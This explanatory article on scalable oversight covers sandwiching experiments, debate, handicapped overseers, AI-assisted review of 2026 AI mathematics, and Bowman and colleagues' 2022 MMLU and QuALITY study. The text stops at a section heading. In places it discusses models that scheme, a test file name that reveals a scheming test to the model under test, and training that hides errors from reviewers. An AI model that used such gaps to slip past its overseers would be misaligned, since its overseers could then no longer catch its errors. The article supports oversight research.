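# Handicapped human overseers as stand-ins for humans supervising superhuman AI

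## Why researchers weaken the overseer

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Its methods are hard to test because no existing system outperforms every human at everything, and if one did, nobody could easily check whether the supervision had worked. Researchers therefore handicap the overseer, meaning the person (or the model standing in for a person) who must judge or guide the AI system's work. They choose an overseer without the relevant expertise, allow too little time, or hide information that the AI system has. They then compare the overseer's verdicts with an answer they already know.

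Researchers need such experiments because of how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, illustrated the problem with a graph in which AI progress brings harder and harder tasks within reach, while the difficulty of the hardest task a person can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross. For example, a model that writes a whole code base may leave subtle bugs in it, and human reviewers are not good at finding bugs. This failure does not require any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system that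 learns from human approval may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people approve of. It can then produce answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways nobody notices.

A model with superhuman ability can still be trained if its results can be scored automatically or judged by people. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, makes moves that top players probably could not recognise as good, but the rules of Go settle who won, and that signal is enough for training. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) contrasts Go with "fuzzy tasks", such as giving health advice or summarising a text, where no simple algorithm can score the result and a person has to judge it. Even on fuzzy tasks, a model can outperform people while they are still able to judge its work. Cotra cites a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human ratings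 until its summaries of Reddit posts beat those the posters had written. The raters could still judge the summaries. When training pushed too hard on a learned model of the raters' preferences, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, and the researchers added a penalty for straying too far from human writing. Anyone could see that this output was bad, whereas scalable oversight is meant for cases where the raters could not tell.

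### Scoring a method when nobody knows the answer

Most proposals for supervising superhuman AI use AI systems to help people evaluate AI systems. They rely on the hope that checking is often easier than producing. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug can usually confirm it once an assistant points to the faulty line and the input that triggers it. Researchers have to test by experiment whether such help is enough, but suitable test questions are hard to find. Irving and Askell observed that if a question has an independent source of truth, engineers can train a model on that source directly and don't need the new method. If it has none, nobody can tell whether the method produced the right answer. Leike similarly wrote that a test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have a known correct answer. A task that meets the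 first two requirements will usually fail the third.

Researchers can still test oversight on questions the overseer cannot answer, as long as someone else knows the answers and can check the overseer's judgments. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions where the experimenters know the truth and the judge does not.

### The sandwiching design

Cotra generalized this into a method called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

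Cotra's leading example was health advice. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected that it could advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. By default it did not give such advice, because it had learned to continue a text as a random internet user might. The challenge was for people who knew less about illness than the model to get the best advice it could give.

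*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes how an experiment on this example might go. A group of people with no medical training tries to prompt or train the model until it gives only appropriate advice. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also debunked findings and uninformed social media posts, and the group cannot easily tell these apart. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only consistent answers backed by reasonable-sounding evidence, though this is not guaranteed to work. Once the group is satisfied, clinicians examine the result.

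The design has three roles. The non-experts know what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some of the skill or knowledge needed to do it or check it reliably. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires but does not reliably apply it. In the paper's terms, a model is capable if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on good examples, makes it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable but still performs badly when someone simply asks. The experts have everything they need to supervise the task. Their only part is to provide the expert reference, which is the best supervision anyone could expect of the overseers. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the non-experts and the model, which a scalable oversight method has to bridge.

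The work has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, check its behaviour, and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review its behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again, with the experts scoring each attempt. At the end, the researchers judge whether any technique of the type under study is sufficient for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do.

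The overseers may not receive expert input while they work, whether from people or books, so the laypeople in the medical example may not consult the medical literature. Without this rule the exercise would be trivial, since anyone can improve a model's medical advice by fine-tuning it on advice that doctors wrote. Supervisors of a model that surpasses all doctors would have no comparable source of expert advice.

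Some expert knowledge can still get into the method even if none reaches the overseers, because the researchers who run the outer loop see the experts' scores and revise the technique in response. People supervising a broadly superhuman system would have only the inner loop, so Bowman and colleagues aim for techniques with which overseers succeed on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models.

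Besides medicine, Cotra imagined people who cannot program training a model to write code, people who know very little economics or physics training it to answer long questions in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages, perhaps with a dictionary, training it to translate between them. In each case, experts would first train the model themselves to set the performance that the weaker group should match. Her guesses about how the weaker group might do this included using models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, splitting a problem among many people, and training the human workers better.

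An early critic of the proposal doubted that the problem would be so easy to solve, pointing out that sandwiching situations are already common. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but even after centuries of practice, the two together still tend to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in the law. One reply is that an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That much study is impractical for an ordinary contract, but AI assistance might make the equivalent of a year's thought practical. The reply depends on such thinking being something that can be divided up and delegated, which nobody in the exchange claimed to have shown.

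Sandwiching is also limited to tasks for which there are experts the experimenter can trust. Leike considered it less general than planting flaws in the material. In that design, a person or a model inserts a subtle error into a real response, the evaluator sees either the original or the altered version, and a randomised trial measures whether assistance helps the evaluator find the error. However, the evaluator may learn to spot signs of tampering instead of mistakes. Moral questions also make it harder to use expert judgment as the reference. According to a later review beneath Cotra's proposal, people largely agree on the standards for judging medical advice, but sandwiching would probably not capture the harder ethical questions about what an AI system should do.

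### Debate and consultancy

The practice of having a less informed judge oversee better informed parties is older than the name "sandwiching". Irving and Askell's 2019 essay describes it as a way to study debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because one side wins only if the other loses, the systems can be trained much as they are for Go. The central hypothesis is that the best strategy is to give true, useful answers. A judge can follow an argument they could not have invented, and each debater has an incentive to expose the other's misleading claims. The hypothesis can fail if the judge is weak. For example, a strongly biased judge may reward whichever debater appeals to that bias, and debate would then amplify it. Irving and Askell guessed that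 debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and harms below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

AI systems of the time could not conduct a real debate in natural language, so the essay proposed that humans play all the parts. For the result to be informative, the experimenter must know the true answer, the false answer must look plausible to the judge, and the debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge. The judge must also be able to check some facts, so a debate over a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless.

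"AI Safety via Debate" describes two informal trials. In the first, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, a single pixel revealed by each side. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions. In the second, experts in theoretical computer science debated before laypeople. The liar won the first of these debates. The layperson had misunderstood the question (whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal), and the honest expert, unaware of this, never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions along the way. Both trials are early examples of the method, since the judge lacked information in the picture game and expertise in the expert debates, but neither was a controlled experiment.

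Debate experiments usually use consultancy as a baseline. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. With no opponent to object, a persuasive adviser with the wrong answer can mislead the judge more easily. If judges are more accurate after debates than after consultancies, the difference is evidence of how much the opponent helps.

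Debate also suits sandwiching because it puts a debater assigned the wrong answer under pressure to make the best case for it, whereas an ordinary assistant may be too well behaved to test an overseer. Bowman and colleagues saw this as a way to confront overseers with capable, misleading behaviour even from a model that is normally helpful.

### Choosing the handicap

Cotra published her proposal in March 2021, and that August Daniel Ziegler, a machine-learning researcher, set out what a good sandwiching project needs. There must be a trustworthy way to score the outcome, using experts or some other source of truth. The model must be able to do better than the labellers who train it. There must also be headroom, meaning that ordinary methods, such as training on the labellers' ratings, fall well short because they aim the model at the wrong target, not because the model is too weak. Ideally,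 a larger model trained the same way would do no better. Finally, the researcher should have a simple plan with a real chance of working.

Ziegler distinguished two ways of making labellers worse than the model. One is to recruit people who lack expertise, in the hope that they resemble future humans faced with models whose knowledge and concepts they do not share. The other is to artificially limit how long labellers can think or how much material they can see, in the hope that they compare with a present model roughly as unrestricted people will compare with a superhuman one. Ziegler thought that this usually makes the analogy "a bit strained", though he still expected to learn a lot from it.

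In Ziegler's worked example, the artificial handicap makes answers easy to check but makes the gap between the model and its overseers less convincing. Labellers would train a model to answer questions about a long document while each of them saw only snippets of about 200 tokens, or some 150 words. Ziegler gave the project five out of five for scoring, because people who read the entire document can say whether an answer is right, and four for its plan of attack. He gave it only three for the model, because the model's superiority would come from the restriction, and two for headroom, because a model trained on short documents might do nearly as well without any new technique.

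Researchers now often use reading tests of this sort, especially QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and any fluent, college-educated reader of English should be able to answer the questions, but only after understanding the story thoroughly. Experimenters can therefore turn an able reader into a weak overseer by cutting the reading time or hiding the text, while having the correct answers throughout. Bowman and colleagues used a timed version in 2022 for one of the first sandwiching experiments. According to the review beneath Cotra's post, written some 20 months after the post appeared, not much sandwiching work had followed.

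A commenter on the same post recommended much the same shortcut, which was to take people who could solve the task and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. The commenter added that this might miss the harder cases, because people will eventually need help supervising work for which they have not developed the right concepts, or which they could not understand even after years of study. Someone who has had five minutes with a QuALITY story would probably see the answer with perhaps 20 more, but extra time might not help a person supervising a system that reasons in ways no human can follow. The value of all these experiments therefore depends on whether a handicapped overseer resembles a person supervising a system more capable than they are.

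## Listing what a real overseer would lack

To judge how closely a handicapped overseer resembles a real one, the experimenter needs a description of the real one. The experimenter should therefore list what people would lack if they had to supervise a system better than all of them, before looking for restrictions that reproduce it. The list has seven entries.

1. Facts. The overseer does not know something on which the answer depends. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can say that an illness is not a heart disease but cannot say what it is.
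2. Time and attention. The overseer could check any single piece of work but not the whole quantity, as when programmers receive more AI-written code than they can read.
3. Sight of what the model saw or did. The overseer gets a result without the documents, experiments or intermediate steps behind it. An engineer might give a coding agent an instruction and come back an hour later to a finished program.
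4. The ability to follow long reasoning. Each step is within the overseer's grasp, but the argument runs to hundreds of pages and a late step relies on a condition set near the beginning.
5. Concepts. The work rests on an idea that no human has formed yet, so no textbook could supply it. Some of the moves of chess programs may be of this kind.
6. Awareness of what is missing. The overseer has one of the gaps above, does not know it, and approves the work with confidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an AI researcher that tests whether another model is secretly pursuing aims of its own and names the file "scheming_test.py", which tells that model what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
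7. Anyone better to ask. After the overseer has given a verdict, no person, book or answer key can show whether it was right. A patient who doubts a family doctor can see a specialist, but specialists supervising a model that surpasses all of them have nobody to refer the case to.

The gaps often occur together, but they need different remedies. An extra week helps an overseer who is short of time, but not one who lacks a concept. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between understanding and resources, such as labour and monitoring tools, and counts both towards an organisation's capacity for oversight. It warns that automating AI research could strain both, by producing more experiments, code and decisions to review per day while reviewers lose the detailed knowledge they used to gain by building the systems themselves.

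### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians are already in a similar position. In 2026, AI systems settled questions that specialists had worked on for decades, and some of the answers were much easier to check than others.

The Jacobian conjecture was among the easiest to check. It concerns polynomial maps that take a point with several coordinates to another such point. If the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone near any point, and according to the conjecture it can then be undone as a whole. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample in three dimensions with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was a casual post on X, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. A reader can check the map with some calculus and arithmetic. The determinant is −2, but the map sends the points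 (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it can't be undone as a whole. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL, in an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

None of this required anyone to understand how such a map could exist. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that at first sight it looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to vanish for it to be constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables, the degree of this map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation, but Tao had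 no completely satisfactory explanation for one crucial step and used a calculation instead. An overseer can thus be certain that an answer is right without understanding the idea behind it, provided that the answer comes in a form that is quick to check.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 were much harder to review. They reported solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, all from one internal model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A reviewer would have needed time for hundreds of papers and specialist knowledge in many fields. Outsiders also saw little of how the work was produced. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed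 model* (2026), and people outside the company could not run the model.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error in one had invalidated an argument and, with it, a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably come to light. A sign error is a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse, and a competent mathematician will usually recognise one when somebody points to the line. The withdrawals are therefore poor evidence that readers lacked facts or concepts. The hard part was checking every line of a long argument closely and knowing which other papers relied on it.

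Mathematicians can use a computer to check long reasoning, which most fields cannot do. They can write a proof in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check every step. According to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did.

A successful check, however, establishes only the theorem stated in the code, and a reader still has to find out whether it is the one in the paper. Among 290 results released with code, Xena counted around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its code matches only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw that there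 was code but didn't examine it would have believed that a computer had checked the whole conjecture. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI system, and as of November 2026 nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

In December the same question came up about a far more famous problem. In six papers, OpenAI claims that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted one central theorem, which supplies one such space. One is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many, but readers still have to follow that argument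 themselves.

### Concepts nobody has yet

A computer check of a proof does not supply the idea behind it, and most fields have no such check. How badly a missing concept would hamper overseers depends partly on whether people can learn ideas that only a machine has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

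They first had to find the ideas. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations, and every position it explores produces a pattern of activity in its neural network, which one can write as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the continuation that the program preferred with ones it had rejected. They looked for a second list of numbers, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

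v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours lists of mostly zeros. Each list chosen this way was a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts failed one of two tests. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second checked whether a concept was new. The researchers tried to reconstruct it from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games and during games by human grandmasters, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave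 the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

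| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade chess players learn early not to make, and still stand better. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes a failure with a concept about giving up material for space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but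 missed it in another one afterwards. Several times grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

Only four players took part, and all of them had the lesson, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may partly have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, and they call the result a proof of concept. Even so, it suggests that people can sometimes learn a concept they lack. But these players were among the best in the world, and they still missed about half of the puzzles. They could also trust AlphaZero's moves because it was indisputably better at chess. In a field without wins and losses, they would not have known which odd-looking choices were worth copying.

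### Errors the overseer does not notice

When the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines, they could see which puzzles they had got wrong. Overseers at work seldom find out which of their judgments were wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes this problem worse. Training a model on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes are then concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

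Help from an AI system can also hide errors from the people it assists. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them typical of oversight work, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Unaided panels of three people answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and 36.7 per cent of those that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. Other panels saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with brief reasons. They were right on only 20.6 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but their overall accuracy was almost the same as the unaided panels', at 61.7 per cent, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right.

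The researchers had shuffled the candidate answers and hidden the model's confidence to discourage people from simply deferring to its first choice, but this did not help much. On a set of questions about lying models, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another answer on the list was right. Among people who picked an answer from the list in those cases, only 11 per cent picked the right one, which is worse than chance. In a different kind of help, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on Gemini's errors was 21.8 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent without help. These comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference. They are still a good reason to report accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong when testing an oversight method,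 because overall accuracy can rise while overseers get worse at their job of catching the model's errors.

### Judgements on which experts disagree

In all these cases somebody had the right answer, but nobody has it for some of the work that people most want AI systems to do. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan to have AI systems carry out alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The plan would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next, more capable model is not scheming. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence for this, such as honesty tests and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, because they cannot find out by giving the new model the power to do serious harm and watching what happens. Somebody then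 has to judge how strong that evidence is.

Many proposals for scalable oversight break a hard judgement into parts that a person can handle. Debate and similar methods rely on a single person to give a clear and correct verdict on each part. In a safety assessment, one part might be how relevant an experiment on a misbehaving model is to whether the next model will scheme. Experts who agree about what happened in the experiment may still disagree about its relevance, and if they misjudge it, every assessment that cites the experiment may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up the task is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

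Putting the parts back together is also hard. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten. Papers written by copies of one AI system may share assumptions that no reviewer has noticed, so even ten correct verdicts on ten papers could lead to a badly overconfident assessment.

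The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He accepts that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and he worries most about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing because they never get to see the answer. But much of alignment research is experimental, and people have a good record of judging experimental science. Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that experimental work also requires many small judgement calls, including which behaviours to test for and how to interpret them. They also point out that science has often corrected its mistakes only after many further experiments. For example, physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an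 invisible medium called the aether. A similarly persistent mistake about whether a model is safe could lead a company to release the model before anyone finds the mistake.

On either side's view, the designer of a sandwiching experiment has no expert reference to score the overseer against where experts disagree. Scoring against a majority vote of the experts would only measure whether the overseer agreed with the majority. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using either tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, or research completed too recently for the model to have learned the outcome in training. Both would make useful tests, but neither includes the judgements that prompted the argument, since experts must find the first kind easy to judge and the field must have settled the second.

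### What real overseers keep

Listing only what real overseers would lack would make the experiment too harsh. Real overseers will be weak compared with the model, but they will still be able to reason, reread, run tests and talk to one another, and a handicap can accidentally remove these abilities. A small language model standing in for a person may fail to follow an argument that most adults would understand, and a paid rater with five minutes per question has no time to call a colleague. The rule in sandwiching that overseers may not consult experts or books also removes help that real overseers would have, since doctors supervising a superhuman medical model could still consult their colleagues and the medical literature.

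Consultation can achieve a good deal even when nobody consulted knows the answer. Yin and colleagues propose a way of measuring a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option from that specialist's field. Most of the time the specialist can only rule the option out. If there are K options, and q is the share of those questions on which the model avoided the rejected option, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy is

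A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90 per cent of the time is right about 70 per cent of the time. A rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the tester needs more labels for the same precision. The number is multiplied by 1 + (K − 2)/A, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy, which comes to nearly four in this example. The method works only if the right answer is among the options and lies within somebody's field, so it can help when knowledge is scattered among many people but not when nobody has it.

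Overseers will also keep their tools, which are improving along with the models. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can have their own papers formally verified. An experiment that asked mathematicians to judge long proofs without a program like Lean would impose a difficulty that some of them no longer have.

People supervising AI systems may have one advantage over people supervising other people. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs and other records of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously in a way human employees would not accept. An experimenter who hides the model's working from the overseer should therefore be able to explain why a real overseer would not have the logs, or could not make sense of them. On the other hand, Carlsmith observes that researchers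 often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and may not have the same evidence about an AI system.

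## A complete experiment from start to finish

In the experiment that Bowman and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022, one group of overseers lacked facts and another lacked time. Both groups worked with a chat assistant that could supply some of what they lacked but often made mistakes. The assistant was weak by today's standards, and one of the two tests is no longer hard for language models, which now score above 90 per cent on it, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026). The experiment is dated, but it is small enough to examine in detail, and Bowman and colleagues listed most of its faults themselves.

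The researchers wanted to know whether any existing task and model would fit Cotra's proposal, which nobody had yet tried out. For a task and model to fit, careful people had to do badly on the task when working alone, and the same people had to do much better with the model's help. The researchers let the overseers talk to the model. Conversation was an obvious method of oversight to try before others such as debate, though they did not expect it to be the best.

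### Two tests and ten recruits

The test of missing facts was MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, many of them taken from practice papers for exams. One question gives a patient's blood test results after a thyroid operation, and the person must choose which damaged vessel would explain them. Every question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 per cent right. Bowman's team expected the assistant to have learned many of the relevant facts in training but to be poor at combining them, which left something for the person to contribute.

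The researchers used QuALITY, the reading test on short stories, for the other group and allowed five minutes per question, which is enough time to check a passage or two. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, had already checked that a quick keyword search would not be enough. They gave people 40 seconds with a text and five more seconds to answer, and on half of the questions most people answered wrong.

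Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each test. It paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers, but the researchers thought they all made a serious effort. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help.

The experiment departed from the full sandwiching design in two ways. First, the recruits could only talk to the model, not retrain it as Cotra's non-experts could have. Bowman and colleagues argued that success under this restriction would be nearly as good as success in the full design, because developers could later train the model on the answers people had obtained from it.

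Second, answer keys replaced experts. This made scoring quick but limited the experiment to questions with one clear answer. It also removed the original design's comparison with a model aligned by experts. The more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps a human expert as the evaluator. Users who may know little about software development guide a model as it writes a specification, and the expert takes no part in the writing.

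Answer keys can also be wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that a manual check of part of the test found errors in a "non-negligible" proportion of the questions. An overseer who answers such a question correctly may be marked wrong. The QuALITY key is the majority vote of people who read the texts without a time limit. Pang and colleagues threw out nearly 12 per cent of the original questions because these readers could not agree on an answer or found the question unclear.

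### Talking to the assistant

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Anthropic had used human ratings to train it to be helpful in conversation. The overseer chatted with it on one side of the screen and saw the question, the four options and a five-point confidence scale, from pure guess to certainty, on the other. The assistant saw the question only if the overseer typed or pasted it in. In the QuALITY version, the assistant had the whole story from the start, and when the five minutes ran out, the program submitted whichever answer the overseer had selected.

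A reset button cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation but left the text on the overseer's screen. The researchers had noticed that the assistant rarely contradicted itself, so one mistake tended to affect everything it wrote afterwards. After a reset, the overseer could ask again and see whether the answer changed. On each MMLU question, overseers exchanged an average of 10.9 turns with the assistant and reset it twice. On QuALITY, they averaged 6.3 turns and rarely reset it, probably because of the time limit.

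The overseers soon learned to mostly trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. In one MMLU question, a deed allowed only houses on large plots, and the overseer had to identify what kind of legal provision this was. The overseer asked the assistant to define the terms in the answer options and say which would cover such a restriction, then reset it and gave it the whole question. Both approaches gave "negative covenant", which was correct.

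On QuALITY, people could check the assistant's claims against the story. They asked the assistant for a quotation and searched the story to see whether it was real. Even a paraphrase was useful if it mentioned an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

### The scores

The researchers also tested the model alone. In the simplest version, they gave it the question and took the option it assigned the highest probability. In the strongest version, the model reasoned step by step 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model answered from that attempt. For MMLU, this version also included five sample questions with correct answers.

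| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model in its best condition | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, group vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The group vote gave more weight to more confident people. With the assistant, people scored 18 points above their unaided averages on MMLU and 28 points above on QuALITY. They also beat the best model condition by about ten points on both.

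The capability gap was much clearer on QuALITY than on MMLU. When the researchers asked the model directly, it did exactly as well on MMLU as the average person. In its best condition it scored eight points higher than the average person, but a group vote of unaided people matched that score. On MMLU the overseers and the model had nearly equal ability but different knowledge, and such a pair can help each other even if neither can supervise the other.

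Bowman and colleagues gave no margins of error. The assisted and unassisted scores come from different random samples of 100 questions, while the model's scores come from the full validation sets. If people tended to get the same questions right and wrong, random sampling alone could shift a human average by eight to ten points in either direction. The improvement over unaided people is too large for sampling to explain, but the ten-point lead over the model is less certain.

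### The share of the gap recovered

A gain of 18 points means more when experts are 20 points ahead than when they are 60 points ahead. One can therefore divide the gain by the distance between the unaided overseers and the expert reference:

share of the gap recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

For the two tests this gives

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8 ≈ 55 per cent

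QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9 ≈ 63 per cent

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) uses the same ratio, which it calls "performance gap recovered", for experiments in which a small model supervises a larger one. A value of 0 means that performance is no better than the weak supervisor's, and 1 means that it reaches the upper limit. The paper's upper limit is the large model's score after training on correct answers, whereas the upper limit here is an estimate of what human experts would score, so it doesn't measure what the model could do.

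Overseers would have recovered 26 per cent of the gap on MMLU and 41 per cent on QuALITY without any oversight, just by copying the model's answers in its best condition. Only the other 30 and 22 percentage points that they recovered are therefore evidence for the method.

The expert figures are also uncertain. No group of experts sat the MMLU test, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8 per cent. They used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams where they had them, such as 87 per cent for the US medical licensing exams, and made "an educated guess" for the rest. The recovered share is 55 per cent with their estimate, but it would be 65 per cent if experts scored 85 per cent and 48 per cent if they scored 95.

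The QuALITY figure comes from an actual test, but the test-takers were ordinary readers with unlimited time. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions and scored the majority vote. Using group votes throughout would be fairer, and it raises the recovered share on QuALITY from 63 to 83 per cent and lowers it on MMLU from 55 to 50.

The unassisted score depends just as much on whom the researchers recruit. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 per cent on MMLU questions, nearly 23 points below Surge's recruits in Bowman's study. Overseers like those would have started 55 points behind the experts instead of 33. A recovered share therefore means little without the scores used to calculate it.

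### The two recruits who beat the model

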